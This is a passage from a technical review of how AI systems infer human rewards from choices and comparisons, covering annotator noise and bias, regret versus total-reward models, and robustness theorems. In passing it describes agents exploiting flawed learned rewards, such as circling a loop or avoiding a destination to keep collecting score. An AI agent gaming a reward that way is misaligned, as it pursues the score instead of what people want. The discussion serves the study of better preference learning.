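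Correcting for similarity doesn't always improve the inference. In simulations, each model gave better inferences than the other when the simulated people chose according to it. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A learner can't list every possible movement, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of movements. In two of the three tasks, inferences from one person's demonstration generally varied less from sample to sample with the correction. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the inferences varied more with the correction. Nobody knew the true rewards, so the experiment measured the consistency of the inferences, not their accuracy.

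Context can also change choices in ways that neither model allows. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A but similar to it makes people choose A more often. Under the Boltzmann model, a new option can only reduce the shares of the existing ones. The similarity correction would usually reduce A's share further, because the new option is similar to A.

The attraction effect may matter little in practice. Most demonstrations describe each option with a couple of numbers, such as a price and a quality score. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) found only five studies that reported the effect with more realistic options, and could not replicate any of them. Annotators usually compare whole texts, which are more like the realistic options. An analyst can check for the effect by showing people the same two options with and without a third and seeing whether the odds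 between the two change.

### People who change while they answer

All the methods so far assume that the user does not change between the first question and the last, but users can get tired. If a user's β falls from 2 to 1 halfway through a questionnaire, and the questions about time come before those about comfort, a model with one β will infer that comfort matters half as much as it does. Putting the questions in random order makes fatigue affect both weights about equally, and repeating a few early questions near the end shows how far β has fallen.

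Practice can also make people's choices more consistent. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment by John Hey in which 53 people made the same 100 choices between gambles in five sessions. On average, participants changed 11% of their choices between the first and second sessions and 9% between the fourth and fifth. The improvement was small, and individual rates varied widely, from 1% to 21%.

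Users may also still be learning what they like. Suppose a commuter first believes the motorway is better by 1, and learns after ten mornings that the coast road is better by 1. At β = 1, an analyst who counts all mornings equally would on average infer a gap of 0 after 20 mornings, 0.78 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000. Ignoring the first ten mornings would remove the error, but the analyst may not know when the learning stopped. Fitting the early and late answers separately is a simple check for this kind of change.

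*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. It first considers a person whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. An observer can do almost as well as this person by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's.

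But such a person may reveal nothing about the other options. Someone who takes the coast road every morning might love it or might like all roads equally, and both fit the assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that its average error about the rewards will shrink, however long the observation lasts.

The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that gradually become correct. This person keeps making mistakes, so the observer can learn about every option. The observer counts how often the person has chosen each option, takes logarithms of these frequencies and divides by β, which gives the rewards up to an additive constant. If the person's total error after T choices grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the average error shrinks to zero.

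This guarantee requires that the observer know β and that β stay constant while the person learns. The bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest choice. With two options and βd = 8, 1 divided by that probability is about 3,000, so the bound is useful only when the person tries every option fairly often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer could also match the choice probabilities of this second kind of learner. They add that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know every reward exactly, which makes the model a questionable description of a person with limited abilities.

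### Mistakes, indifference and preferences that vary

When a user gives different answers to the same question, one answer may be a mistake, or the user may be indifferent or want different things at different times. A Boltzmann model fitted to the answers alone gives the same result in each case, but a program that acts on the result should respond differently to each.

Rieskamp and colleagues report that people reverse about 25% of their choices when they see the same pairs of gambles twice and the gambles have nearly equal average payoffs. This would happen if people had a clear preference in every pair but picked the wrong gamble 15% of the time, or if they never made a mistake but were indifferent in half the pairs and chose at random in those pairs. Hey's experiment has the same ambiguity, because people had to pick one of the gambles even if they had no preference.

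The simplest remedy is to let people say that two options are equally good or that they can't compare them. Christiano and colleagues did this with raters comparing video clips. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and left out pairs that raters couldn't compare. Ties made up 31% of the full set of Chatbot Arena votes. If those voters had been forced to choose and had done so at random, half of their answers would have looked like mistakes.

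If a user is indifferent, a program can stop asking and choose the cheaper or safer option. If the user made a mistake, the program should aim for what they would choose on reflection. It can show them the two conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Tversky's students would probably have revised some of their choices, because they were almost certain that their preferences contained no cycles.

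If the preference really varies, neither answer is wrong, and averaging them is a poor solution. For the commuter with the Thursday school run, an assistant that learns a single preference for the coast road will be wrong every Thursday. Adding the missing feature, here the day of the week, fixes this. A pattern in the apparent mistakes is the sign that a feature is missing.

Annotators can also split evenly because they fail to notice a large difference between the options. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes questions that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as with a subtle error in a fluent answer. The Boltzmann model assigns a small reward gap in both cases. When the difference is hidden, the right response is to help annotators find it by giving them more time or better tools.

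The paper suggests that response times could help distinguish the two. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the choice carried almost none. But the difference between the bars was always visible, so the experiment doesn't show how long people take when they overlook a flaw. Someone who never notices the flaw may answer as quickly as someone who is sure.

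## Systematic biases and wrong assumptions about what users compare

Annotators tend to find longer answers more helpful, and they often prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both among the common errors in preference data. These biases push many people's answers in the same direction, so they don't average out as noise does. Under the Boltzmann model with any β above 0, annotators choose the better option more than half the time, so with enough answers the majority is right.

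Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1, but length adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the long one. At β = 1, the log-odds of choosing the short answer are 1 − 2 = −1, so about 73 annotators in 100 pick the worse answer. If an analyst ignores length and tests whether the short answer is better by 1 or worse by 1, these choices give odds of exp(46β) in favour of the wrong conclusion. Lowering the analyst's β from 1 to 0.1 cuts these odds from about 10²⁰ to 1 to about 100 to 1, but no positive β reverses them. A negative β would reverse them, but it would also reverse the conclusions drawn from comparisons between answers of equal length, which people mostly get right.

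If length is one of the features and a bias adds a bonus proportional to the difference in length, the fitted weight on length includes that bonus. Like a constant bonus for concise answers, which the cycle test can't detect, the bias then can't be detected from the model's fit. Only outside evidence, such as a fact-check, can distinguish a real preference for long answers from a bias towards them.

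Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report signs of bias in two RLHF datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some close votes would flip by chance, but noise alone would not move the averages so far in one direction. The causes are less clear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a test of the still unconfirmed hypothesis that annotators' working conditions shift their answers.

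### Biases as changes to planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied biases in people who plan several steps ahead. They simulated the people, because nobody can choose a real person's bias or check an inference against their true reward. An ideal planner works out the value of a situation with the Bellman equation:

value = max over actions of the average of (reward + γ × value of the next situation)

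The average covers everything that might happen after the action, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

| Part changed | Bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Boltzmann noise | Worse actions are sometimes chosen |
| Probabilities | Optimism | A 50% chance of gaining 1 can feel like 73% |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | An 80% chance can feel like 94% |
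| Rewards | Prospect bias | A loss can hurt twice as much as an equal gain pleases |
| Adding up rewards | Extremal bias | The most intense moment counts, not the total |
| Discounting | Myopia | Distant rewards count too little or not at all |

Chan and colleagues created 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate reward functions. A learner observed up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. When it modelled biased people as Boltzmann choosers with β = 10, it did far worse than with the correct model, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The high β probably explains part of the poor performance, since fitting a lower β to biased behaviour helped in Ghosal and colleagues' gridworld.

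A myopic person plans only a few steps ahead, so they walk to a small reward nearby when a larger one lies beyond those steps. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice doesn't account for this planning limit, so it interprets the choice as a preference and infers that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one.

The learner could avoid this even with an imperfect model. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better inferences than the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong type of myopia helped. When a person planned only a few steps ahead, modeling them as someone who discounts the future steeply worked better than modeling them as a Boltzmann chooser.

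Chan and colleagues also found that behaviour with a known bias can be more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In one simulation, a driver merges into a lane between two other cars, and the learner must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead all merge in much the same way, so their behaviour gives less than 0.01 bits of information about the weight. Drivers who plan three steps ahead merge if the weight is low, but leave the road to overtake if it is high. A learner given the correct planning horizon gains about 1 bit of the possible 2 from their behaviour.

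The same was true in the random environments, where every type of bias except prospect bias had some strength at which 30 actions revealed more about the reward than a perfect planner's would. Strong optimism revealed the most. Chan and colleagues also prove that in the extreme case, a perfect planner's actions reveal nothing about the reward and a biased planner's reveal everything. Their proof for biases without randomness uses an artificial planner that encodes each reward function as a different plan, so it shows what is possible rather than what people do. To gain from a real person's bias, a learner would need a precise model of it, which is much harder to obtain than the type of bias alone.

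### A separate β for each answer

Horter and colleagues avoid writing down a formula for each bias. They ask a language model to judge how likely it is that an annotator's answer reflects a cognitive bias, and use its estimate, D, to set β for that answer:

β = σ(k(t − D))

Here t is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment t = 0.40 and k = 30, so β is close to a step function of D. An answer with D = 0.3 gets β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets β = 0.05.

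One of their examples is a puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. D should be high for an annotator who makes this mistake, so that the answer counts for little, and low for one who avoids it, so that the answer counts almost fully, even though the question makes the mistake likely.

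This can reverse a biased majority, which a single β can't do. When the fitted reward gap is zero, each answer pushes the gap in proportion to that answer's β, so one unbiased answer outweighs three biased ones if its β is more than three times theirs. But β then measures how far to trust an answer, and the formula no longer describes how people choose. With a gap of 1 and the two values of β above, the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1.21.

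Horter and colleagues tested the method on a collection of questions covering 29 types of bias. They built training data in which three quarters of the answers favoured the biased option and the rest favoured the unbiased one. They trained a reward model on these answers and used it to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters. With β set for each answer, the language model gave the unbiased answer to 67.6% of new questions, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or chosen at random, it did so less than 2% of the time. In those cases it chose the biased option far more often than the training data did, because it learned to give whichever answer scored higher.

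The method also helped with other mixtures of training data:

| Biased answers per unbiased answer | Unbiased after training, β = 1 | Unbiased after training, β set per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A test on a smaller collection of 205 questions confirms that β must depend on the chosen answer. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the language model was right 9.4% of the time, about the same as with β fixed at 1. When β depended on the chosen answer, the model was right 54.6% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 21 test questions, but the difference is very large.

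The method's benefit depends on the judge's accuracy. In the larger collection, the judge was another small language model, which identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. Horter and colleagues reached this accuracy by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types the judge consistently got wrong, then reversing its scores for those types. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point.

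They also added random errors to the judge's scores until its accuracy was 57%. On average, the changes to β still helped slightly more when the judge was right than they hurt when it was wrong. But they only recalculated β in this test and didn't train new models, so it doesn't establish that a judge this weak could overcome a 3-to-1 majority.

One objection is that the judge now decides whose preferences count. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. They add that an AI system shouldn't inherit mental shortcuts that people need only because their time is limited.

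The reply is convincing for the Linda puzzle, where the popular answer violates the laws of probability, but weaker for matters of taste. A judge that treats a liking for long answers as a bias will overrule people who want the detail, and there is no answer key to show that this is wrong. The judge may also share people's biases, since language models learn from human writing and feedback. How much the annotators' answers contributed is also unclear, because the baselines didn't include a model trained only on the judge's outputs.

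### Total reward and regret

Sometimes people answer carefully and without bias, but the learner is wrong about what they are comparing. In robotics and games, annotators often compare two short clips of behaviour. The usual Boltzmann model assumes that they compare the total reward collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If nothing is left to chance,

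regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose two clips each show the commuter driving for ten minutes in equal comfort, towards work in the first and away from it in the second. With a reward of −1 for every ten minutes, both clips total −1, so the usual model predicts a 50/50 split. But the driver in the second clip has wasted ten minutes and needs another ten to get back, so that clip has a regret of 2, while the first has a regret of 0. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that 88% of people will prefer the first clip.

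The two models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision, so the clip's regret is also high.

Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a simple delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model predicted their answers better than the total-reward model, with an average log loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, although the answers remained hard to predict (guessing gives 0.69). Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal play more often when there were few comparisons, though both models did well when there were many.

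The regret model has a weakness, because it assumes that people can recognise the best decisions. But if people compare clips by total reward instead, and all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison. A learner therefore can't tell a penalty of 1 per step from a bonus of 1 per step, and an agent given the bonus would avoid its destination to keep collecting it.

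*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner misreading regret as total reward gives each action a score equal to minus its regret. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total score still chooses the best action every time. Training may even be easier, because each score already accounts for later consequences.

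Estimation errors can undo this. If the scores around a loop of actions add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that treats them as rewards can keep going round the loop to collect more. It is safer to pick the highest-scoring action in each situation.

The regret interpretation also makes better sense of how developers train chatbots. They usually train a chatbot to choose each reply for its own score, ignoring later turns in the conversation. This method, though a strange way to use a reward, is correct if the score already measures how good a decision the reply was.

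### What people believe about the agent

The regret model assumes that people imagine a perfect agent taking over at the end of the clip. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suggest that people instead judge each action by what would follow if the agent behaved as they expect. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if annotators choose it because they expect perfect driving, a trained car that drives clumsily may go over the edge.

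Dandekar and colleagues simulated this in a small grid with cliffs, where an agent moved at random some of the time. When it moved at random half the time, its average score was −7.4 if the simulated annotators knew this and −8.5 if they expected it to be perfect. When it never moved at random, it scored 7.9 with annotators who knew this and 3.5 with annotators who expected random moves half the time. But when it moved at random 10% of the time, it scored lower with annotators who knew the rate (1.5) than with annotators who thought it was perfect (3.1).

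They also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their answers. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it crash, and a control group saw neither video. All then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

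No value of β corrects for a mistaken belief that most annotators share, but giving them better information might. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators recordings of the agent's current behaviour before they answer, and updating the recordings as training proceeds. They warn that the recordings must be representative, because a developer could steer the answers by leaving out the agent's failures.

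### Options the person never considered

A choice also depends on what else was available. Suppose snow has closed the coast road and the learner doesn't know. A relaxed commuter takes the motorway because it is the only way to work. After five such mornings, a learner that starts with equal odds and uses β = 1 reaches odds of 148 to 1 that the commuter is hurried. At β = 0.3 it still reaches 4.5 to 1, although these mornings provide no evidence about the commuter's preferences.

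Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Such errors sometimes do no harm on average. Suppose a person would make the same choice from either of two lists of options. Half the time the person has the first list and the learner assumes the second, and half the time the lists are swapped. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss from using the wrong list is then exactly zero. A wrong list sometimes happens to make the learner more confident in the truth, and swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain.

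The loss of reward is largest when the person's list of options and the learner's list each contain options that the other lacks, and the best option is only on the learner's list. In one simulated example, a person had two bad paths to choose from and picked the one that crossed slightly less lava. On the learner's list, that path was the longest and crossed the most lava. The learner inferred that the person liked both long paths and lava, which was the opposite of the truth. Across the simulations, errors of this kind reduced reward by about 2.1 units on average, and by 24.7 in one case. No other kind of error reduced it by more than about 0.2 on average.

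Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that the learner assume a long list of options. If the list includes everything the person considered, and they chose the best of at least two unequal options, their choice can't be the worst on the list. But this doesn't help when the person had only one option, as with the peanuts and the snow. The learner then needs to find out what the person could see or do. Comparison questions largely avoid the problem because both options are on the screen.

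### Training people to fit the model

An analyst can train people to make comparisons the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught everyone the game's rewards, then tried to make some people compare total reward and others regret.

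In one method, people saw the total reward or regret of each clip while they chose. This isn't practical, because it requires knowing the reward the learner is trying to find, but it shows how far people can be influenced. In another, people were taught to work out these quantities themselves. The simplest method changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

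| Method | Target | Did answers fit the target model better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Display the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people | Total reward | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Teach people | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people, then switch to a new game | Total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people, then switch to a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
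| Change the question | Total reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The groups had about 40 people each when the quantity was displayed, but only 9 or 10 in the other experiments. The last column is based on comparing performance curves by eye, without a significance test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training failed to carry over to the new game because the training was tiring. People in that group reported more trouble concentrating, and calculating regret takes more effort than adding up rewards. The control group's answers were also fairly close to the regret model already, which left less room for improvement.

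In a version of the game with random outcomes, the question was changed to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would consider the reward in a clip together with the prospects at its end. The change instead moved their answers significantly towards the regret model.

One objection is that the training might just teach people the reward function, which would improve their answers under any model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their full results don't support this explanation, and the control groups had learned the same rewards. They also say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. Their experiments can't test this for people's own values, because the experimenters supplied the rewards. Chan and colleagues suggest going further and training people to act short-sightedly on purpose when giving demonstrations, because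 demonstrations with a known bias can be more informative, but they haven't tried this with real people.

Answers can also fit a model better and still be less useful. People taught to compare total reward did so more consistently than the control group, yet the reward function learned from their answers was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in comparisons of total reward. Before training annotators to follow a model, an analyst should therefore check that the reward could be recovered from answers that follow it perfectly.

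## How much error in the choice model reward inference can tolerate

No choice model describes people perfectly, so an analyst needs to know how much damage an error of a given size can do to the inferred reward. Theorists' answers range from none to almost unlimited, mainly because they make different assumptions about the data and measure errors in the reward differently.

### Small errors that do large damage

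*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic theorem and an optimistic one. Both measure the error in a choice model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's true probability to the probability the model gives it, averaged over the person's real choices. A perfect model has a divergence of zero.

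The pessimistic theorem applies to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to some angle. Hong and colleagues prove that for any dataset, any assumed model and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half its largest possible value. This person stays within the limit in every situation, and the recorded actions are exactly the ones they are most likely to take.

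This person follows the assumed model under every reward function except one. Under that one, the person's choices have very high probability density in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The intervals are so narrow that the person seldom chooses an action inside them, which keeps the divergence between the two models small. But because the density there is so high, inference with the correct model would select that reward. Inference with the assumed model, which has no such intervals, selects a different one.

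Such a person is unlikely to exist, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because their quirks must match the recorded actions. The construction also doesn't work for comparisons, because with only two options the error can't be confined to a narrow interval. A tiny divergence therefore forces the true and assumed probabilities to be close on every question. The log-odds are then close too, unless an answer is nearly certain.

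### Errors that stay in proportion

The optimistic theorem requires strong log-concavity. This means that if we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the reward parameters, the curve bends downward everywhere, by at least some amount c. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence here is an average over the situations that the person actually meets, under their true reward.

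With unlimited data, the learner picks the reward with the lowest average log loss. Because the loss has curvature of at least c, a true reward at distance e from the learner's choice has a loss at least ce²/2 higher. The KL divergence is the gap between the true reward's loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve, so the true reward's loss exceeds the learner's by at most the divergence. Therefore ce²/2 is at most the divergence, which gives the bound. This argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model. The published proof is less secure because it drops a term as if it were a KL divergence, which would require the person's choices to come from a different distribution.

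Suppose a user with β = 1 and a true reward gap of 1 answers at random 10% of the time. They pick the better option 70.8% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the KL divergence between these two choice distributions is 0.0013. An analyst who ignores the random answers infers a gap of 0.89, an error of 0.11. If the analyst allows gaps between −2 and 2, the smallest value of p(1 − p) in that range is c = 0.105, and the bound on the error is 0.16. If gaps may be as large as 8, c falls to 0.0003 and the bound rises to 2.8, which is too loose to be useful.

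With several weights, a single comparison adds no curvature in directions it doesn't test. The proof still works if the comparisons together add curvature in every direction.

Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a person in the middle of a small grid who should go up if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between. Seeing this person go up is evidence for two separate ranges of the parameter, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other. Boltzmann comparisons with linear rewards are log-concave, but the random-answer term that Christiano and colleagues added to protect against slips removes this property because it flattens the likelihood curve for surprising answers. Log-concavity also usually fails when a neural network computes the rewards.

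Hong and colleagues then tested some common biases. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with a 30% chance of each step going the wrong way. The person either underestimated this chance or discounted the future too steeply, and the learner assumed neither bias. In a lunar-landing game, the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from a simulated pilot who misjudged the engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

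They also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The more of this imitation the researchers blended into the assumed model, the more accurately they inferred the pad's position.

These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer. The experiments also improved the model by blending in the correct behaviour, which is the most favourable way to improve it. An analyst who corrects only one of two biases that offset each other could make the estimate worse.

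### A wrong β and a wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the choice model leave the order of all possible plans unchanged. They consider people who choose sequences of actions, and they assume unlimited data. A wrong β then changes only the scale of the inferred rewards, so the order stays correct. This remains true if β depends on the person's reward function, for instance because people who care more are also more careful. Skalse and Abate prove that no other departure from the Boltzmann model is certain to preserve the whole order.

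If the analyst needs only the best plan, the choice model can be wrong in far more ways without doing harm. The person only has to take each action sometimes and the best ones most often. This tolerance does not extend to a model that assumes people never err.

The theorem about the best plan does not conflict with the rankings that uneven attention reversed, because the two results allow different reward functions. Skalse and Abate let the reward function take any form, so some reward fits any such behaviour exactly. When the reward has only two weights and must fit answers to many different questions, often no reward fits exactly, and the one that fits best can put the options in the wrong order.

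A wrong discount factor, the γ that shrinks later rewards in the Bellman equation, is much more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor may not give a nearly correct order of plans, although Skalse and Abate expected in 2022 that it would. The paper uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all plans alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5.

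Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a café and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 on entry, so the two amounts cancel, and a learner that assumes 0.9 can't tell from behaviour whether they belong in the reward. But if the real discount factor is 0.89, the loss counts as only 890 and every visit to the café gains 10, which would outweigh anything the commuter cares about. With larger amounts, a smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect.

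Restricting the reward function can remove the problem, since a reward that includes only travel time and comfort cannot include such payments. The gridworlds of Hong and colleagues had this advantage. Their theory also gives an extremely loose bound on the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With their five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the bound allows a KL divergence of up to 500 for confusing a discount factor of 0.98 with 0.97.

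Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous choice model is robust to small changes in behaviour. For example, at β = 1, reward gaps of +0.001 and −0.001 between two options produce choice rates of 50.025% and 49.975%, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Under their distance measure, this reversal is the largest possible error, because the measure ignores the size of rewards. But a program that acted on the reversed preference would lose only 0.001 in reward per choice.

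They criticise Hong and colleagues for the opposite fault. Ordinary distance between parameters treats two tiny, opposite rewards as nearly the same, and a reward and its double as different even though they rank every plan alike. They add that real data rarely identify a single reward function, as Hong and colleagues' bound requires. To find out how much an error matters, an analyst should measure the loss from acting on the inferred reward, which neither distance measures directly.

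### Why a wrong β still matters in practice

A wrong β did considerable harm in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues. This is consistent with the theorems, which apply to a learner that can match the observed behaviour exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result that a wrong β is harmless for such a learner. With few answers, however, the learner has only a rough idea of the behaviour, and the assumed β determines how far each answer moves its estimate away from the prior.

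If the weights are bounded, assuming too low a β can distort the learned reward even with unlimited data, because the learner can't enlarge the weights enough to compensate. Suppose a user with β = 3 has a weight of 1 on each point of comfort and 0.5 on each ten minutes saved. They choose an extra point of comfort 95% of the time and a saving of ten minutes 82% of the time. If the learner assumes β = 1 and keeps all weights between −1 and 1, it can predict at most 73% for either choice. It therefore sets both weights to 1 and concludes that the user values a point of comfort and ten minutes equally. Given a choice between saving twenty minutes and gaining a point of comfort, the learner would choose the time, although the user is indifferent.

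### Separating wants from mistakes

All these theorems assume something about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could infer how people err from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward. So without assumptions about the planner, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function.

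The Boltzmann model has a small version of this problem, since (−β) × (−w) = βw. A commuter who takes the coast road 73% of the time may prefer it and usually choose correctly, or may prefer the motorway and usually choose wrongly. Analysts rule out the second reading by assuming that β is positive, but people's choices can't confirm that assumption.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But some absurd explanations are barely longer than that minimum:

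- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and always fails.

A realistic explanation needs extra detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify the strength of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, but they only argue, without proof, that the realistic one is longer. They do prove that the exact reversal of the realistic explanation, with the opposite reward and an opposite planner, takes only a few more characters to write than the realistic explanation itself.

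One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. In any ordinary language, reversing a reward takes only a minus sign.

Another reply is to treat biases as a sensible use of limited time and brainpower, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they also object that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

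The best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's result is that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. A program could be given similar assumptions, such as that people usually choose what is better for them. The result is therefore a reason to state such assumptions openly. It counts against learning everything from data, but reward inference could still work. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, and found this difficult without prior knowledge.

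Even if all the explanations predict the same behaviour, it matters which one is right, because a program that tries to satisfy a reversed reward will do the opposite of what the person wants. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, contrasts this with physics, where an engineer can use either of two theories that always make the same predictions.

### Preferences close to certainty

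Analysts often use a fitted model to predict comparisons that nobody has made. These predictions become fragile when β is high, because most answers are then nearly certain. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example in which people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. The log-odds are 4.60 and −3.89, which add up to 0.70, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to B 67% of the time.

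Now suppose two training runs reproduce the 2% exactly, but one learns 98.01% instead of 99% and the other learns 99.99%. Each is within 1% of the correct figure. The first model predicts that people prefer A to B 50% of the time, and the second predicts 99.5%. (The paper gives 96% for the second model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

The sensitivity is p(1 − p) for the predicted preference divided by p(1 − p) for the learned one. Here it is about 22, so a small error in the learned preference becomes about 22 times as large in the prediction. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that sensitivity has no upper limit in any smooth model that depends only on reward gaps, so replacing the logistic curve with a normal one doesn't help. Hong and colleagues' bound becomes loose for the same reason, since c is tiny when answers are nearly certain.

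Collecting more answers of the same kind improves the estimate only slowly. In 100 answers, there would be about two mistakes under one model and almost none under the other, so a single mistake can change the estimate a lot. Asking people to compare A and B directly works better, because their answers are much less predictable and therefore give more information about the gap between A and B.

### When only the order matters

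Many applications don't need accurate probabilities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a program picking the best of several responses needs only the order of their rewards. If the rewards are all positive, squaring them changes the predicted probabilities but not which response is picked. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response wins its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

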